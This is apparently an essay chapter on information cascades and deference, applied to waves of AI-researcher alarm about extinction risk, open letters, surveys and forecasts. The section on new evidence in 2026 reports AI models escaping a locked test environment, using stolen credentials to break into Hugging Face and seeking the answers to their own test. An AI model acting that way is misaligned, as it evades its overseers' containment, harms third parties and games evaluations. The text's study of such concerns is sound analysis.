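Safeguards against copying are easily confused with safeguards against fear. If specialists answer anonymously but in sequence, and each can see the earlier answers, a cascade forms just as it would if they were named. A simultaneous show of hands prevents that cascade, but it does little to reduce the fear of hospital employees who know that their director favours the treatment and will see how they vote.

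| Cause of agreement | Most useful safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | Simultaneous first answers, or impressions written down in advance | People may have influenced one another before the meeting |
| Deference to a well-informed early speaker | That person speaks late or submits a written answer | A run of agreement may drown out her evidence |
| Reputational herding | Simultaneous answers, which the organiser later scores for accuracy | Experts may give the answer they expect from everyone else |
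| Concealed opinion | A secret ballot that members trust | Nobody can be held to account for a careless or self-interested vote |
| Shared evidence | Asking for sources, and recruiting people who have different ones | The field may have only one good source |

A board that doesn't know which cause it faces can collect sealed answers with sources, circulate them without names, hold a discussion, and then take a second sealed vote. This takes more time than going round the table, so it makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse. With a panel of only three experts, the board could skip these steps and let them talk.

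## Public waves of alarm among AI researchers

AI researchers have mostly given their opinions on the risk of human extinction in open letters and social media posts, without the safeguards a panel can use. Everyone can see who has already spoken, people choose when to join in, and those who disagree usually leave no public record. The largest wave came in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Three earlier open letters help show how much of it was new.

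### Three open letters

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wrote in the preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern.

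Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed the statement, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private. Hendrycks said many people in the field wrongly thought that only a handful of their colleagues were so worried. In Kuran's terms, they did not know one another's thresholds for speaking out.

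Later signatories probably knew some of the earlier names. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. It then reached staff at the AI companies, so an undecided employee could have signed because Hinton had.

In October 2025 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 by that evening, and its website later showed 71,390. About 99 percent of the signatories thus signed after the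 first names were public. The list is little guide to opinion inside the AI companies. Their leaders did not sign, although Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did (Stephen's Lighthouse, *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*).

Company employees wrote the third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which was published on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the signature list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day had 1,134 names, including 533 Anthropic employees and 330 OpenAI employees. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

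About six in seven of those people had therefore signed by the end of the first day, many of them probably before there was a public list. The organisers may still have told them who else was signing. The order of the list isn't evidence either way, because senior people come first and anonymous ones last. The 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, could not have been trying to impress the public, and some may have feared the consequences of giving their names.

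People with very different beliefs also signed this letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the pace of progress was dangerous yet. Gao, who signed this letter too, described a deadly race that people had to slow down to survive. The letter does not mention extinction, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused its drafters of playing down the danger. The blogger thezvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed more people to sign.

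An open letter doesn't show how many people disagree with it. By one estimate that thezvi quoted, the signatories of one letter made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, had no opinion, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter.

### September 2026, hour by hour

The table covers the first day of the September wave in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was then seven hours ahead of San Francisco. Most of the times come from posts on X that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. The approximate times for Aidan Clark and Samuel Marks come from their posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting.

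| Time (UTC) | Post |
|---|---|
| September 8, about 17:30 | Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, writes that he is asking himself for the first time whether things are moving too fast |
| September 9, 00:04 | Jacob Coxon announces that he has resigned from Anthropic |
| 01:27 | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that Coxon is correct |
| 04:42 | Jason Wolfe of OpenAI responds to Hubinger and calls the pace of progress terrifying |
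| About 06:20 | Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, supports Coxon's account |
| 16:15 | Anna Wang of Anthropic says that her peers commonly feel this way |
| 21:24 | Drake Thomas of Anthropic writes that he and his colleagues are truly scared |

Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards AI that improves itself. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives soften this in the press but express fear in private.

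Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure it does what people intend). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported both men's statements by 07:33. Over the following week, dozens of people in the industry publicly supported Coxon, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

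Senior figures soon joined them. On the evening of September 9, Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The next morning, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," while setting out a plan to keep building. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed to Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside the companies, though that does not mean they endorsed a probability of extinction.

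Coxon had made one claim about the danger and another about what his colleagues believed, and the people who replied mostly confirmed the claim about beliefs. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They know first-hand what they believe and what they hear their colleagues say, so the replies are good evidence that a substantial group of insiders is sincerely afraid, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

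The posts also can't show how large that group is. The staff estimates for the July letter cover about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If only one in a hundred agreed with Coxon, about 260 people could have replied in support.

People who repeated the warnings sometimes made them stronger. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that Hubinger had put the chance of extinction at over 10 percent "this decade". Hubinger had written "within the next decade", so the change cut the period from ten years to about four. Authors strengthened the claims about beta amyloid in the same way.

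### New evidence in 2026

Researchers had new reasons to worry that summer after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a locked test environment. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two models found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

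In June, Anthropic had published research on how much its models were speeding up their own development. The models were already writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase.

This evidence explains the July letter, which appeared a week after the disclosure, better than it explains the September wave. At least one signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, cited the breach as a reason for signing. Coxon resigned seven weeks after the breach, and Hubinger, Wang and Thomas mentioned no newer finding in their posts. New evidence may still have changed some minds. Clark wrote that he was doubting the pace for the first time hours before Coxon posted.

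The breach is a single piece of evidence, however many people cite it. It showed that a model could escape its containment and attack another company while pursuing a goal nobody had intended, but concluding that AI might kill everyone takes several more steps of reasoning. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

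### Whether the repliers were copying

Two days after Coxon's thread, Lichtenberg (2026) suggested in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the wave might be an availability cascade or an information cascade. Someone who replied to Coxon was in an information cascade only if she would have supported him regardless of her own evidence.

The people who replied first seem unlikely to have got their views from one another's posts. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Thomas and Wolfe had all signed the July letter, so they were publicly worried about the pace of AI before the September posts. The letter is too mild to prove that they already expected a serious chance of extinction. But Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and also backed Coxon, wrote that his job there had been to think about how to prevent such an outcome. Chivers describes Christiano as a longstanding believer.

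The replies also differed from one another, which makes a cascade less likely. Wolfe did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Hubinger gave a number, and Thomas wrote about his willingness to give up his shares in Anthropic.

Copying is a better explanation for what happened outside the companies. Most people have no private evidence about superintelligence and have to judge by who seems worried. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British member of parliament had proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. The two politicians may have been responding to experts, to voters or to each other. An availability cascade fits this stage better than an information cascade, because people heard the claim repeatedly.

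### Opinions people already held

Many repliers wrote as if they had long believed this, and Zeteo's staff asked what had taken them so long. That fits people revealing an opinion they had concealed better than it fits people suddenly inferring one from Coxon's thread. CNN's sources said the fear was a common subject at parties and social events in Silicon Valley. One researcher who had recently left an AI company said that most people there would see some chance of AI killing everyone.

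If researchers were concealing their opinions, Hubinger's post may have mattered more than Coxon's. Coxon had already left the company and could criticize it freely. Hubinger still worked there and led a team, so his post showed other employees that they could agree in public. Wolfe, the next person in the table, responded to Hubinger's post rather than Coxon's.

But the opinion was already public. Amodei and Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Hinton had put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent that year. Coxon described something milder than the preference falsification in Kuran's examples. Researchers who talked freely among themselves used more careful language with outsiders, perhaps because they did not want to sound foolish or embarrass their employers. Some may also have had no occasion to give a number until a colleague's post was widely seen.

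Replies claiming to have long held the view are weak evidence by themselves, because people misremember their earlier opinions and often don't want to look like followers. Anonymous surveys from before September are a better check (see "Dismissal, deference and private opinion among AI researchers").

### Publicity and a receptive audience

Coxon's thread had 169 million views by September 13, far more than earlier warnings with much the same content. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 had drawn about one million. Leike had been more senior than Coxon, so neither content nor seniority explains the difference.

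Part of the explanation is planning. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) reports in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of AI risk, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and says it looked like a well-executed campaign, but he rejects the idea of a conspiracy. He thinks Coxon was sincere and that nobody, including Coxon, expected so large a reaction.

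The public had also become more willing to listen. Lambert attributes this to the breach at OpenAI and the models' mathematical breakthroughs, which came after earlier warnings had failed to spread. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centres. In a recent poll, 64 percent of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing.

Coordination and a receptive audience can explain when and how far the warning spread, but not why the people who replied believed it. Luck may explain much of the rest. Measuring its role would require rerunning the week with several separate groups of people, as the Music Lab experiment did with songs.

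### How the belief spread inside the companies

Even if everyone who replied was sincere and had held the view for years, they may not have reached it independently. A new employee might adopt a respected colleague's estimate over lunch and repeat it in public two years later. The replies would then reveal views that people had kept private, but those views would have spread through deference.

Lambert writes that staff at OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with "a religious energy" and that this environment distorts their view of technical progress. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. He also thinks insiders overestimate how much AI can speed up its own development, because models are superhuman in some areas and poor in others, and human organisations remain a bottleneck.

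His evidence about the culture comes from his own and his friends' experience, and he concedes that many insiders have repeatedly been right about AI when others were not. That record is a reason to take their forecasts of progress seriously, but it is less relevant to extinction, on which nobody has a record. The high share of Anthropic staff who signed the July letter also doesn't show that they deferred to one another, because worried people may be more likely to join Anthropic, or its staff may see stronger evidence.

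The 70 comments that signatories attached to the July letter give some idea of their reasons. Several signatories cited their own observations. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up progress, though he did not know where this would stop. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and was still shocked by the recent pace. Others cited colleagues' conclusions. Wolfe thought the matter urgent partly because many experts considered an explosion in AI capabilities plausible within two years, and Dawn Song of Meta also mentioned what many researchers think.

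The first-hand reports are mostly about the speed of progress. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the conclusion that rapid progress could lead to extinction depends on arguments, and far more people can repeat those arguments than have checked them.

The science writer Philip Ball objects to how journalists treated the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. He was dismayed that so few reporters asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from, and thinks they assumed that people who make a technology must know best.

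Critics had already called the 2023 statement "self-serving hype", as Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported. Coxon and Thomas denied that the new warnings were marketing, and Thomas wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Their responses address the charge of insincerity, but not Ball's argument, since he thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth.

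A better reply is that the idea predates the companies. Ball himself cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking. That history weakens the claim that the industry invented the story, but it makes Ball's question about where the beliefs came from more pressing. An interviewer could ask each respondent what they thought before entering the field and which argument changed their mind. If most named the same two or three authors, their agreement would add little to the strength of those authors' arguments.

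## Dismissal, deference and private opinion among AI researchers

Researchers can copy one another in dismissing a danger as easily as in warning about it. Dismissal is less well documented, because people who think a subject is not worth their time seldom write down why. The best-known case in AI is the dismissal of a line of research that later succeeded, and hindsight makes the people who rejected it look more foolish than they were.

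### Neural networks after 1969

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of simple neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. They proved, for example, that if each unit sees only a small part of a picture, such a network cannot tell whether the figure is all one piece. The proofs did not cover networks with several adjustable layers, which nobody yet knew how to train well. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to these networks would be sterile, and called it an important problem to confirm or reject it.

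Many researchers came to believe that *Perceptrons* had shown neural networks in general to be a dead end. Sociologist Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) traces how this happened. Anyone who had worked through the book's proofs would have known that they covered only single-layer networks, so people who cited them against every neural network were probably relying on the authors' standing or on other people's summaries. They treated a guess about networks with more layers as an established finding, as also happened with claims about beta amyloid.

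Much of the retreat had better reasons. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had first-hand evidence. It had tried and failed to train networks with several layers, and had moved on to other engineering problems before the book appeared. The rival approach, which gave computers explicit symbols and rules, was also producing impressive programs, and its central assumption seemed like common sense. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls that in 1983 he couldn't see how a machine could handle language unless someone deliberately built in the connection between words and meanings.

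Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 under a supervisor who had recently lost faith in neural networks. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), the supervisor kept urging him to switch. The supervisor had changed his mind after seeing a program that could discuss a world of toy blocks in English, so a student who obeyed him would have been deferring to someone who was responding to evidence.

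Researchers returned to neural networks in large numbers after 1986, when Hinton and two colleagues showed that a training method called backpropagation could make those with several layers learn useful features. One would expect a public demonstration to revive the field if many people had stayed away because they thought the approach did not work. But we cannot tell from the revival whether they had reached that opinion themselves or adopted it from others.

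### Early reactions to AI risk

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers, convened by the president of their professional association, reported general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument was that the problem is too distant to work on usefully. Someone who repeats the comparison may have weighed that argument or may just have enjoyed the joke.

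The following year Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the same association when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 percent said in more than 25 years and 25 percent said never. Etzioni published the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that he had asked about timing, not danger; a person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still think it dangerous.

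A survey from the same year did ask about danger. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) asked researchers to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task. The median respondent gave 5 percent to the worst, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Some may have given a small number only because the form asked for one. Even so, the public jokes were a poor guide to what researchers would say anonymously.

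The gap suggests that some researchers kept their concern to themselves, but they may never have thought about the question until someone asked. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, offered a further explanation in 2023. He wrote that researchers want to feel good about their work, and that this had made him slow to take the risk seriously. Such a motive can lead many researchers to the same view independently, even though they appear to be copying one another.

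### What later surveys found

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), from University College London, is the largest survey since then. The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers whose AI papers were posted online between 2020 and early 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 gave usable answers. The paper appeared in March 2026, but respondents answered in June and July 2024, before most of the events that alarmed researchers in 2026.

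The table compares it with the 2016 survey and with one from 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that concentrates on existential risk.

| Survey | Usable replies | Response rate | What researchers had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median of 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Half gave 5% or more |
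| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

The last two results are compatible, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction may still worry most about criminals using it next year. In the UCL survey, 10.6 percent named malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse and 8.8 percent misinformation. More people named hype, at 5.1 percent, than extinction. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, and smaller numbers named advanced AI, the disempowerment of humans or safety in general. Together with existential risk, these four categories cover at most 12 percent of respondents, and fewer if some answers fell into more than one category.

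Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's summary for the public, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because researchers can name something else as their greatest worry and still be concerned about the existential threat. Etzioni's headline had a similar fault.

The two teams disagree about which question is better. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that a question about extinction promotes the idea it is meant to measure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that its survey had the higher response rate and that AI Impacts made more effort to reduce nonresponse bias. The wordings suit different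 purposes, since an open question shows what is on people's minds, while asking for a probability shows how seriously they take a danger once someone raises it.

Low response rates affect the two results differently. If people who take extinction seriously were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figures would be 33 percent instead of AI Impacts' 50 percent, and 1.7 percent instead of UCL's 3.4 percent. If they were half as likely to reply, the true figures would be 67 and 6.6 percent. Extinction would remain a rare answer to the UCL question in either case, but the 2023 survey alone is not enough to tell whether a majority of the field shares the concern.

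Results also depend on who counts as an expert. In a report by MIT Sloan, specialists in AI risk put dangerous capabilities first on their list of the most severe harms. People who already fear those capabilities may be more likely to become specialists, and specialists have also spent more time studying the arguments.

### Private answers and public statements

In 2024, 87 percent of the UCL respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The public warnings two years later were far more pessimistic. But Jacob Coxon, whose resignation Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, was describing people at the leading AI companies, while 77 percent of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents in companies were more likely than the others to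 say that the public worries too much about AI. Most of them probably did not work on the most advanced models, so testing Coxon's claim would require a confidential survey inside the companies that build those models.

In 2024, four in ten respondents to the UCL survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent supported it (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by autumn 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

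If the two samples were comparable, this would be a large change, because wanting to slow down is a stronger position than not wanting to go as fast as possible. It also goes further than the July 2026 letter, which called only for the tools to control the pace. But the proportion who favour slowing could differ greatly from the proportion who favour stopping, and researchers who are alarmed may be more likely to reply to a survey held at a time of alarm. If they were twice as likely to reply, a bare majority of respondents would again mean a third of the field. Asking the UCL respondents their 2024 questions again would measure change more cleanly.

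The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and the surveys also serve different purposes. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment published with the letter that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. A letter changes what researchers know about one another. Publishing a survey can do the same, but respondents don't know the result when they answer.

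### Why a private answer may still be borrowed

A confidential survey removes the fear of looking foolish or disloyal, but not the influence of what respondents have already learned from colleagues. A survey of 4,260 researchers can therefore include many answers about what researchers think, yet as evidence about whether AI is dangerous, those answers may be equivalent to very few independent ones. Suppose each of n people estimates a risk, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. If all the estimates are equally accurate, averaging them is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 4,260 people, that is about ten independent estimates if the correlation is 0.1, and about 98 if it is 0.01. Surveying more people can never raise this number above 1/r.

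Nobody knows the correlation for AI risk, and the UCL results only hint at where opinions come from. Among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype (10 percent, compared with 2 percent). This pattern looks like shared reasoning, since someone who expects no AGI has little cause to fear it. It could also come from two circles of colleagues, each passing on a whole set of opinions. However, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the field does not divide neatly into an alarmed camp and a dismissive one.

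### When almost everyone is wrong in the same direction

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked within a year or two, unlike forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark scores rose faster than most forecasters had expected. The median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. New results soon suggested that both figures were much too low.

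According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an earlier group's forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention. Epoch AI, which helped analyse those forecasts, says the survey behind them was designed to track something like the view that AI will soon automate its own research, so it may have attracted people who expected fast progress.

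Forecasters who have never spoken to each other will err in the same direction if the world surprises them all, so a shared error doesn't necessarily indicate herding. Suppose their forecasts form a bell curve centered on what the public evidence suggests, and progress turns out two standard deviations faster than that center. About 98 percent of them will have guessed too low.

A survey from spring 2026 shows how people can agree without consulting one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record on other questions) and 3 among the public. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest such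 task was 1.5 hours. METR, which measures this length, had published a long-run trend in which it doubled about every seven months, and applying that trend would have given 3.4 hours. The median forecasts for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks were 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

The timing of revisions would be better evidence of herding. Forecasters who change their numbers after a respected colleague does, in a month with no new results, are responding to the colleague. A website could also hide the consensus from a random half of its forecasters, as Estimize did for company earnings, to test whether seeing it moves the others' forecasts towards it.

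### Whom to trust on AI risk

People who work on AI safety have argued about deference for years, because much of their field began with a few writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence in the early 2000s, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book brought the warning to a wide audience.

One reason to rely on the early writers on AI risk is that a newcomer cannot check every argument about how AI might develop. An estimate from someone who has thought about it for ten years is probably better than one made in an afternoon. These writers also took the subject seriously when most AI researchers did not. Lewis's 2017 defence of epistemic modesty supports deference in general but leaves open which experts to follow. In 2015, a newcomer who deferred to AI researchers at large would have paid the risk little attention, whereas the few who specialised in it thought it was urgent.

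In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk too much weight. He cited Yudkowsky's 1999 prediction that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest, and his later belief that his own small team might build transformative AI by about the same date. Critics replied that Garfinkel had picked the failures, some of them from Yudkowsky's youth, and left out his large success in noticing the problem early. Both sides accepted that a track record matters, but they disagreed about whether identifying an important question is evidence that someone can estimate the probability of an answer. These do seem to be different skills.

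Deference also makes it hard to see how many people have thought about a question independently. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a report that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Many people in the field used it as their starting point. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 two years later, anyone who was deferring to her had reason to move too, and an outsider could have mistaken one person's change of mind for a trend. A reader commenting in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that social pressure had pushed estimates like hers too late, but concedes that this is very hard to disprove.

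The usual proposal, also made for expert panels, is that people report their independent impression alongside their overall view. Sam Clarke suggested in 2022 that people who give a date should also say whom they are deferring to. This is easier to do, since someone with no view of her own can answer honestly, and it lets a listener notice when twenty dates come from three people.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) that he had found the pressure to form an independent view stressful, and that deferring to others is often reasonable when deciding whether to enter the field. He thought independent views matter more for doing good research, which requires choosing between untested ideas. Hinton had an independent view in the 1970s, and a more modest student would have taken his supervisor's advice. Other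 students must have held out just as stubbornly for ideas that never worked, but few historians have written about them.
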